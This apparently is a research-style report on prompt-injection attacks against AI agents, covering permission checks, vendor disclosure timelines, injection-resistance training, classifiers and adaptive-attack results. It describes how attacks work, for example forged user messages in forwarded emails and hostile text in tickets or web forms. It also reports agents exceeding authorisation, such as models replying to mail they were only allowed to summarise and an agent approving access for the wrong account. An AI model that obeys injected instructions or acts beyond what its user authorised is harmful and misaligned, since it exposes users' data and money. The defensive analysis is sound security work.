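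In one variation, the user authorised access to one account and the page requested it for another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the server refused. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference and made no attempt in eight runs.

Even when the check blocked an attack, the attacker could still influence the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final summary listed approving the access as a next step, so a user who followed this advice would have granted the access herself.

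Hossen's server had a correct list of permissions from the start, and its software could derive such a list only from tasks in two fixed forms. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive permissions from ordinary language. An OAuth scope for bank transfers would allow transfers of any amount to any recipient, not only the payment the user requested.

In the PAuth system, each service works out which requests the task should produce. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account. She signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program, and conventional software turns the program into a rule that permits a transfer to the Citi account for a quarter of the balance Citi reports. The agent then asks Citi for the balance, and Citi signs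 its answer. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If a hijacked agent requests $301, or a different recipient, Chase asks the user before doing anything.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 requests that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth would have stopped all 634 to ask the user for approval. All 100 tasks ran without asking for approval when their descriptions gave every necessary detail, but only 71 did with the original, vaguer descriptions. A user who answers many such questions may start approving them without reading, a habit that Sharma and colleagues themselves warn about.

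The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model. Each participating service has to translate the task separately and see its text, which may be private. The system also relies on the user to check that text carefully and on each service's model to translate it correctly. All four models the researchers tried translated correctly, although three translated only some of the tasks, and the researchers describe the tasks as favourable.

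PAuth suits a payment better than the sales agent's morning routine. The instruction "Answer the new enquiries" names no recipients or files, so the agent must infer them from the mail. Because PAuth cannot verify a value that depends on a model's reading of a document, it would often have to ask the representative.

A simpler check uses lists that a person prepares in advance. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. By default, all three control which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the values in each call are authorised. In a test with simulated payments, LangChain allowed a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. ScopeGate, a separate program, refused the same call because the attacker's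 account was not on the merchant's approved list.

ScopeGate also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to show how often it would interrupt real work. Somebody also has to keep the lists up to date, which is easier for payout accounts than for a sales team's new customers.

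### Limits on combinations of actions

PAuth and ScopeGate examine the details of each request, while Muruaga's system examines the sequence of actions. It records what the agent does during a session, keeps that record outside the model, and checks whether each new request would complete a combination on its forbidden list. For example, it can let an agent read confidential files and send external mail, but refuse to send external mail once the agent has opened a confidential file.

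The restrictions also apply when one agent passes work to another. The second agent gets a permission only if the first agent has it and the second agent's role allows it. It also inherits every forbidden combination, so it can't do more than the first agent could. A chain like the one in ServiceNow, where a second agent had editing tools that the first lacked, would break this rule.

Muruaga inserted the attacker's request directly after the agent's first legitimate action, so that the test of the system would not depend on how well a model resists injection. The system reduced data theft from 75–100% of cases to zero in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases in a second collection, InjecAgent.

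Attacks that destroy or alter data often need only one action, so a list of combinations does little to stop them. The system therefore also compares each action with a description of the task written at the start of the session. This reduced the success rate of destruction attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle computer. The larger drawback was that agents completed fewer tasks. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

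The agent's usefulness and safety depend largely on which combinations of actions the administrator bans. The sales agent has to read price files and email customers, so a ban on reading any file and then sending external mail would stop it from quoting a price. A ban that applied only to confidential files would let it quote prices, provided somebody had labelled the files correctly. Muruaga's guarantee holds only if the list includes every harmful combination. It also covers only a single session, so an agent that stored a confidential figure in its memory during one session could still email it to a stranger in a later one.

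## What vendors do when a flaw is reported

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can take, but usually only the vendor can repair the flaw that let the attacker in. The vendor often learns of the flaw from a security researcher. Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after it is repaired or an agreed period has passed.

### From report to publication

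The report on AgentForger, the attack that created a forged ChatGPT agent through a link, went through these steps quickly. Zenity Labs submitted it on 4 June 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for software makers. Bugcrowd screened it on 5 June, and OpenAI accepted it the same day. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, and Zenity announced the flaw on 23 July, 45 days after the fix.

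A vendor normally tries to reproduce an attack before accepting the report. This is harder with an agent than with ordinary software, because a model may follow an injected instruction once and ignore it the next time. If an attack works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has about a one in three chance of never seeing it work. So a report is easier to check if the finder says how often the attack succeeded, as PromptArmor did with its five trials of Copilot Cowork.

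The vendor then decides whether the report describes a new vulnerability, a problem it already knows about, or a product working as intended. Reporting platforms also have a category, often called "informative", for accurate reports that the vendor doesn't think require a fix. A finding that the vendor doesn't class as a vulnerability usually gets no severity score, reward or public identifier.

The remaining steps vary in order. The vendor rates the flaw's severity, which influences how soon its engineers start work. It may pay the finder a reward, called a bug bounty. It may also publish a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability, sometimes weeks after the repair.

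Someone who reports a flaw may have to decide when to publish it without knowing when the vendor will fix it. Salesforce acknowledged the ForcedLeak report after three days but said it does not give timelines for fixes, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

### How long the repairs took

The table gives repair times as ranges where only the month of a report or repair is known.

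| Flaw | Finder | Reported | Repaired | Published | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 3 to 5 months |
| ForcedLeak | Noma Security | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 (main repair) | 25 September 2025 | 42 days |
| ZombieAgent | Radware | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 77 to 106 days |
| Copilot Cowork | PromptArmor | Unknown | Unknown | May 2026 | Unknown |
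| AgentForger | Zenity Labs | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days |
| ChatMate | Rubrik Zero Labs | February 2026 | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 32 to 88 days |
| CoreBreak: AWS | Ingber and Ivgi | Unknown | By 31 July 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown |
| CoreBreak: Google | Ingber and Ivgi | Unknown | 16 July 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown |
| CoreBreak: Vercel | Ingber and Ivgi | Unknown | 10 July 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown |

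EchoLeak probably took the longest to fix. Gruss, speaking for Aim Security in Fortune (2025), said Microsoft needed five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw. He said this kind of vulnerability was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Information Security Buzz dates the fix to May, which fits his figure if Aim reported the flaw in early January.

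OpenAI repaired AgentForger in four days but took at least eleven weeks to repair ZombieAgent, a set of ChatGPT flaws that exposed data in connected services such as Gmail. Radware's Zvika Babo reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026), and SecurityWeek dates the repair to 16 December. To stop AgentForger, OpenAI only had to remove one setting from a web address. ZombieAgent involved several flaws and could start from any email or document that ChatGPT read, so the difference in repair times does not show that OpenAI became faster.

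Sources differ on when Microsoft fixed the flaw behind ChatMate, an attack that gave an outsider a live channel into Copilot. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished repairing its servers in April 2026, while Callahan, writing for Forkast, dates the patch to June. June may be when the CVE was published, since Positive Technologies' vulnerability database first listed it on 5 June (*PT-2026-47061*, 2026). Rubrik announced the attack on 30 July in Fiehler's article *Phantom Keystrokes* (2026), shortly before its researchers presented it at the Black Hat security conference.

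All these figures start from the report. Customers were exposed for longer, because each flaw existed before anyone reported it.

### Scores, identifiers and rewards

| Flaw | CVE | Score and who assigned it | Reward | Vendor's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3, Microsoft | Unknown | Repaired, not exploited, no customer action needed |
| ForcedLeak | None known; "pending" at publication | 9.4, Noma | Unknown | Patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses |
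| ZombieAgent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Copilot Cowork | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AgentForger | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatMate | CVE-2026-32193 | 8.8, assigner unknown | $48,000 | Unknown |
| CoreBreak: AWS | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6, AWS; 8.1, NIST | Unknown | Repaired; exposure limited to tools the customer had set up |
| CoreBreak: Google | CVE-2026-18236, for one of two flaws | 9.3, assigner unknown | Unknown | Release notes list both repairs |
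| CoreBreak: Vercel | CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 each, assigner unknown | Unknown | Advisories list the repaired versions |

To score a flaw under CVSS, somebody answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs a login, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly the attack would affect the secrecy and accuracy of data. Each answer has a number value, and a formula combines these values into a score from 0 to 10.

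The US standards agency NIST scored the AWS flaw in CoreBreak at 8.1 under version 3.1 of CVSS. It judged that an attacker could work over a network with only basic access and no help from a victim, and could seriously harm both the secrecy and the accuracy of data. The ease of the attack contributes about 2.8 points and the damage about 5.2, and CVSS rounds up their total, which is slightly over 8.0. If the attacker had needed no login, the score would be 9.1, and the flaw would move from the "high" category to "critical", which begins at 9.0. The 8.6 in AWS's own bulletin comes from version 4.0, which uses different questions and weights, so the two scores don't show that NIST and AWS disagree about the danger.

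Severity scores from different parties are harder to compare. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, while Noma scored ForcedLeak, its own discovery, as Çelebi (2025) reports. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the score later rose from 9.1 to 9.4. Noma benefits commercially if a flaw it found looks severe. ForcedLeak's higher score, 9.4 against EchoLeak's 9.3, therefore doesn't establish that ForcedLeak was worse.

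Severity labels can also differ. A ChatMate researcher calls the flaw "critical" in a post copied into the Positive Technologies entry, while Rubrik Zero Labs lists its CVSS severity as high. Both may be correct, because Microsoft has its own severity scale, on which "critical" does not depend on the CVSS score.

The published score also does not reflect what each company let its agent access. A company whose Agentforce agent could read only new enquiries would have seen the same 9.4 as one whose agent could read every customer record.

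Three rewards for attacks on agents are public. Microsoft paid $48,000 for ChatMate and $8,000 for an attack on agents built with Copilot Studio, its product for making custom agents. OpenAI paid $1,111 for an attack on ChatGPT's Google Drive connector. The Copilot Studio and Google Drive attacks are part of AgentFlayer, a group of attacks that Zenity presented in August 2025. The amounts come from the researchers' own list, mbgsec's *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025).

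Microsoft made its larger payment for ChatMate, which used prompt injection but also broke out of a sandbox through a conventional flaw in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Its value to Microsoft therefore did not depend on how the company rates prompt injection. Microsoft paid a sixth as much for the Copilot Studio attack, though that attack could copy out a company's entire customer database. Three payments are too few to compare the vendors' general policies. Even so, $1,111 probably doesn't cover the cost of developing such an attack, so researchers need another source of income, and many of them work for companies that sell protection.

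### Repairs on the vendor's own servers

The CVE system developed around software that customers install. A CVE record lists the affected versions, and an administrator compares them with the version on the company's computers and installs an update if necessary. The vendor of a hosted service such as Copilot or ChatGPT runs the software on its own servers, so every customer has the repaired version as soon as the vendor changes the program there. Customers have nothing to install and usually no version number to check.

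A CVE for such a service therefore serves more as a public notice than as an instruction to update. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of one flaw, has only a dash for the affected version. Microsoft assigned that CVE itself. A vendor that can issue its own CVEs has much influence over whether a flaw in its service is publicly recorded.

Microsoft publishes some flaws in its hosted services. The EchoLeak record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, carries a tag for flaws that exist only in a hosted service. In May 2026 Microsoft also published CVEs for three Copilot flaws it had already fixed in its cloud. Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) links these disclosures to a Microsoft effort to be more open about cloud vulnerabilities.

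Microsoft and Salesforce seem to have responded differently to similar flaws. The security firm Capsule Security hijacked agents through forms in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an attack it called ShareLeak, and in Salesforce's Agentforce, an attack it called PipeLeak. According to Claw Times (2026), Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it 52 days later, on 15 January 2026, with a CVE and a score of 7.5. Salesforce said that it had dealt with the specific PipeLeak scenario and that agents would now ask for confirmation by default before email actions. It issued no CVE or public advisory for PipeLeak, according to what appears to be a VentureBeat article reposted on diyhaven858, which is a weak source.

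ForcedLeak has no known CVE either. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* described one as pending when Noma published its findings. Zenity's technical account of AgentForger and its press release don't give a CVE. An administrator who followed only CVE listings could have missed AgentForger, which let a single link create an agent in an employee's account until 8 June 2026.

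Customers need to see that notice because the vendor's repair does not undo an earlier attack. An agent forged before 8 June might still have been running on its schedule. Text that an attacker submitted through a Salesforce web form would have stayed in the customer database, so Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions. When a vendor says no customer action is needed, it usually means that customers have nothing to install. They may still have to look for signs of an attack, which they can do only if they know about the flaw.

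Public source code leaves more evidence of what a vendor did. In July 2025 an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into the code of Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. mbgsec later reconstructed what happened from a public archive of GitHub activity. On 17 July Amazon released a version containing the attacker's change. It reversed the change about a day later and released another version on 19 July. The first press report appeared on 23 July. By 26 July the attacker's GitHub account had disappeared, but the archive still identified the changes. Outsiders could not have reconstructed a change on OpenAI's or Microsoft's servers this way.

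CVE records can also contain errors. The Hacker News found that the description in Vercel's CVE record for the Codex package names the OpenCode package instead, and that the OpenCode record lists a fixed version that contradicts the record's own text. A company that automatically matches its software to CVE records could check the wrong package.

Google issued a CVE for only one of its two CoreBreak flaws, the forged approval. Ingber and Ivgi said the reason was that this flaw affected the default settings, while the other affected a newer, optional feature. A company using that feature would have found the second flaw in the release notes but not in the CVE record.

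### Changing the documentation instead of the code

AWS repaired CoreBreak in its hosted service, which now rejects tool calls supplied by a caller. It left a similar shortcut in Strands, the open-source toolkit that Ingber and Ivgi say the service is built on. In April 2026 someone proposed removing the shortcut, warning that outsiders might use it to reach an agent's tools. The project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it, and The Hacker News confirmed that the shortcut was still in the code on 5 August.

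AWS instead added a page to the Strands documentation. In it, AWS explains that whoever writes a tool call into the last message chooses the tool and its inputs, and tells developers to build the message history themselves, not from text a caller can shape. Ingber and Ivgi said AWS told them that this behaviour is the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, in which AWS secures its services and customers secure what they build with them.

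AWS has a reasonable argument. Strands is a toolkit, and the shortcut is dangerous only if an application lets untrusted people write structured messages or change the stored history. Many applications don't, and some may need the shortcut to resume interrupted work. But AWS's hosted service had a similar weakness. If the researchers are right that AWS built that service on Strands, AWS's own engineers overlooked the danger, and a developer at a smaller company could easily do the same. Strands also has a narrower way to resume work, which restores only a tool call that the agent stored before an interruption, so the broader shortcut may be unnecessary in at least some cases.

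AWS does issue CVEs for flaws in the Strands project. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), a bulletin from 31 July, concerns a tool for making web requests. Developers could tell the tool to send a password or key only to approved websites, but the model controlled another setting that could undermine this restriction. The tool therefore failed to enforce a limit that AWS had offered developers. AWS had offered no such limit for the message shortcut, and now warns developers to set one themselves. This is probably why AWS treated the web request flaw as a vulnerability and the message shortcut as a matter for documentation.

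After AppOmni's report, ServiceNow likewise said its agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. The clarification helps administrators who read it before they set up an agent, but existing installations stay as they were until somebody changes them.

PromptArmor itself treated the file theft in Copilot Cowork as a design risk and published it so that users would know what they were accepting. The company separately reported to Microsoft a flaw that let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly. Users who relied on Microsoft's documentation would have expected Cowork to ask before sending messages, even messages to themselves, though Microsoft could reasonably call it a convenience to skip approval for those.

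Until a vendor changes such a design, customers have to accept the drawbacks of a workaround. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint, which prevents an agent from creating the download links used in the attack. Employees can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in applications such as Word.

### Did vendors refuse to act on AgentFlayer?

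In August 2025, Zenity showed attacks on six AI products at Black Hat. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported Zenity's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had patched the flaws in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio, while vendors had marked the rest "won't fix". The researchers' own list and the vendors' later statements only partly support that claim.

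| Product | Status in the researchers' list | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fixed | Paid $1,111 |
| Copilot Studio | Fixed | Paid $8,000 |
| Cursor | Ticket closed | Called it a known issue and advised users to be careful |
| Salesforce Einstein | Ticket closed, more than 90 days since the report | Said it was working on a fix; later said it had fixed the issue on 11 July 2025 |
| Google Gemini | Ticket closed, more than 90 days since the report | Later said new layered defences fix this type of issue |
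| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Same as Gemini | Unknown |

Cursor's response comes closest to a refusal. In Zenity's attack, Cursor's coding agent read a malicious ticket in Jira, a program for tracking software work, and sent passwords and keys from the developer's computer to the attacker. Cursor replied that MCP servers connected to untrusted data are a serious risk. It recommended that users review each server before installing it and connect only to trusted content, and it pointed to a setting that keeps the agent from accessing chosen files.

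That advice would not have helped much in Zenity's example. The developer could have reviewed the Jira connection and found nothing wrong, because the danger came from how tickets were created. Some companies turn every email to a support address into a Jira ticket, which lets strangers write text that looks like internal work. Zenity found hundreds of such addresses. A developer would have had to know how each ticket was created, and the victim in the demonstration did not realise that the ticket came from outside.

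Zenity's claim does not fit Salesforce well. According to the researchers' list, Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on a fix, and that it was closing the case unless the researchers had more questions. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it fixed the problem on 11 July, almost four weeks before the presentation. The researchers may not have known this, since Salesforce had told them that it does not give timelines, and their list still showed no fix on 8 August.

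The Gemini attack used an email or a calendar invitation to make the assistant give false information, such as an attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently deployed defences against this type of attack. It also said that attackers rarely use prompt injection in practice and that most work on it is academic research on hypothetical attacks. This might justify giving the flaw a lower priority, but a finance employee who trusts the false details could pay the attacker the first time somebody tries it.

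For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the researchers reported that attacks they had shown a year earlier still worked. This is stronger evidence of inaction than a closed ticket, although the list includes no explanation from Microsoft. The company had fixed EchoLeak, which could send out data without a click, only a few months before. Microsoft may have seen the older attack as less urgent because the user still had to follow a phishing link that Copilot displayed.

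"Fixed" also has a narrow meaning in the list. For ChatGPT and Copilot Studio, the researchers explained that the injection they had used no longer worked. A vendor can achieve that by blocking a particular wording, so a different wording might still work. Salesforce similarly said it had fixed "the specific issue". With AgentForger, by contrast, OpenAI removed the setting that let a link pass instructions to the Builder, so rewording the instructions could not reopen that route.

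### Flaws and attacks that never become public

Almost all the people who found the flaws in the tables work for companies that sell security products or services. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) points this out about Aim Security. Such companies have good reason to investigate well-known products and to publish their most alarming results. This does not make their findings false, and the vendors' repairs confirm that many of the flaws were real.

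Published cases can give a false picture of how a vendor treats reports, because researchers choose which cases to publish. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports, repairs 60 flaws and refuses to act on 40. If researchers publish five of the repaired cases and 20 of the refusals, the vendor appears to refuse 80% of reports when it actually refuses 40%. The refusal rate could also look too low if researchers prefer to publish flaws that a vendor has repaired and thanked them for. Nobody can calculate how often a vendor refuses from published cases without knowing how many reports it receives.

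Some flaws become public before the vendor fixes them. In a 2025 advisory, the security company Tenable reported that it had bypassed ChatGPT's check on image addresses and that OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix. Tenable had started looking for a security contact at OpenAI in December 2024. While it was waiting to publish, its researchers learned that someone else had already published a similar method. If two researchers can independently find much the same flaw, an attacker could find it too and would have no reason to report it.

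Vendors can check their own server records for attacks, so a vendor's statement that none occurred is stronger evidence than a lack of news reports. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. That conclusion depends on what Microsoft recorded and how long it kept the records. An attack might have been hard to spot, because an employee's ordinary question would have started it and the data would have left through a request from one of Microsoft's own Teams servers. TechRadar reported no detected abuse of AgentForger, which also leaves open the possibility of abuse that nobody noticed.

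## Training and filters against injected instructions

OpenAI closed one route into an agent when it removed the link setting behind AgentForger. Vendors also try to protect agents from hostile text that arrives by any route, and two of their defences depend on recognising an attack. They train the agent's model to ignore instructions in outside content, and they run a classifier, a separate model that scans content for signs of an attack. Both can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, but both make mistakes that an attacker can search for.

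### Training the model

Developers start with an ordinary task, such as summarising an email, and insert an instruction into the email that the user never gave. They pair a good response, which summarises the email and ignores the instruction, with a bad one that obeys it. A common method called direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to make the good response more likely and the bad one less likely. After many examples, the model is less likely to follow instructions in emails and tool results.

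A related method, instruction-hierarchy training, teaches the model to prioritise trusted instructions, which it recognises by their position or by special markers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that this training reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers have tested it mainly on standalone models rather than deployed agents.

Training changes which actions a model is likely to take, but it doesn't add a separate step for deciding whether a text is an attack. If the model misses an attack, it makes the tool call the attacker wanted. In a false alarm, it ignores an instruction the user wanted it to follow, such as a customer's request to send a quotation to a new address. The user may not notice either mistake.

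A fixed set of examples covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks.

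Such training can have side effects. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of it that Meta's researchers had trained to resist injection. Each model acted as an email assistant whose user had authorised it only to read and summarise. Some emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. LLaMA replied to 54.0% of these, and SecAlign to 88.2%. When the emails made no such claim, the rates were still 49.8% and 85.1%, so both models often ignored the limits of the user's request.

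The researchers also gave the models about 4,300 emails with injections that people had written for a public challenge, and asked them to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed an injection, but LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the emails and SecAlign only 54.6%, perhaps because its training had taught it to ignore such text. An administrator who relied on SecAlign's warnings would have missed many of the attacks. The experiment tested only one model trained to resist injections, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's training has the same effect.

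### Filters that scan content

Developers train a classifier on known injections and ordinary messages so that it gives injections high scores and ordinary messages low ones. The classifier then scores each email, web page or tool result before the agent's model reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the product can remove the text, stop the task or ask the user what to do. A classifier can also check the agent's actions before they run. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

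Microsoft combines its filter, Prompt Shields, with spotlighting, a way of setting untrusted text apart from the rest of the model's input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The developer has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more ordinary mail, and because attacks are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 messages a month, ten of which are hostile. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would stop nine attacks, miss one and flag about 1,000 harmless messages. An employee who reviewed the flagged messages would find about one attack in every 112. If the product deleted flagged messages automatically, the legitimate ones among them would go unanswered.

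Filters miss attacks that don't resemble their training examples. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it seemed to address an employee and never mentioned AI. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this weakness with 4,200 pairs of business emails, where the two emails in each pair differed in a single clause. For instance, one email claimed that company policy had authorised the assistant to act, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine.

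Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the false claim than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The test was hard by design, because whether the claim is false depends on what the user has authorised, and the classifiers were given only the email. A filter that was also given the user's request would have more evidence.

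### Results in the 2026 system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. Several cards include results from Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its benchmark uses attacks that people wrote in public competitions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test of attacks hidden in outside content, the share of GPT-Red's attacks that the defending model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the model may do less well against an unfamiliar attacker.

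The second result supports that caution, though it counts up to 15 attempts instead of one. Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and tool use against a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model. The attacks came from competitions Gray Swan held in the first months of 2026, so their writers could not have tailored them to Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

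Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The rates for the preceding model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

| Source of the result | Attacks | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card, internal test | Generated by GPT-Red | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0.21% |
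| OpenAI's card, Gray Swan test | 1,810 attacks from 2026 competitions | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's card, Gray Swan test | Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Anthropic's card, Gray Swan test | Gray Swan's benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's card, Gray Swan test | Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 27.0% in one company's card and 20.0% in the other's, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks, settings or model version. The table therefore can't show whether Astra or Opus 5 resists injection better.

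Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but gives no attack success rates. If Anthropic used the same Gray Swan test, the rate for 15 attempts would be around 2.0% or lower. The company also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

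How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing and which safeguards are on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, VentureBeat reports. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a browser test of Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. Most of the remaining weakness in Anthropic's smaller Haiku 5.5 was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

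Opus 5 did better still in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. With zero successes in 129 independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### A public competition and a tracker

Many of these attacks come from a competition, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes its 41 scenarios: 18 involved agents that use tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a computer. Participants could place text only where a real attacker might, such as in a code comment, a product review or an advertisement. In one scenario, the text told an agent sorting a user's mail to mark an urgent message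 about a contract deadline as read.

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They tried to make the agent take a harmful action without the user noticing. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

The competition was not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested, because Gray Swan designed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as well as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. The number of attacks also does not indicate how often criminals would succeed, because participants chose to spend their time looking for weaknesses.

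Gray Swan later began publishing results for new models itself. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the company's researchers write the benchmarks and keep the test items private so that developers can't include them in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself. Attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates for Anthropic's models were slightly higher. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that companies can run on their own servers, attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time. A company can therefore lose most of this protection by choosing a different model for the same agent.

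PromptArmor, the security firm that reported the file theft in Copilot Cowork, has a benchmark based on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims that this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model contradicts that, unless PromptArmor made the claim before Gray Swan's result came out. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if leading models look vulnerable.

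### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test shows how a defence handles existing attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and design an attack to get around it. The attacker tries a text, looks at what the agent does, changes the part that failed and tries again. People can do this by hand, or a language model can write the new versions.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to them. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

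Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian later got a similar result when they compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, using a different method from the 2025 experiments. Their target was an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send mail. Unchanged emails from their collection made the assistant send a message in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. The success rate rose to 96.7% when another copy of the model wrote the attacks, with up to 15 rounds of revision in each of three separate series.

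The most common trick was to include a forged earlier message from the user in a forwarded conversation. The assistant had recognised a plain claim of permission as a likely injection, but it treated the forged message as the user's instruction. If the assistant refused because a detail was missing, the attacker added it to the forged message.

The attacker in this experiment had more help than an outsider would normally get. It had the assistant's basic instructions, and a third model judged which of its false claims had worked. But a criminal could get some of this help by practising on a private copy of an agent. The researchers sent the best emails, unchanged, to assistants based on other models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

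The 96.7% also includes mild outcomes, because the researchers counted any email the assistant sent as a success, even one confirming that a document had arrived. The figure is not a rate of data theft, since an agent might be more careful with a request for passwords or customer records.

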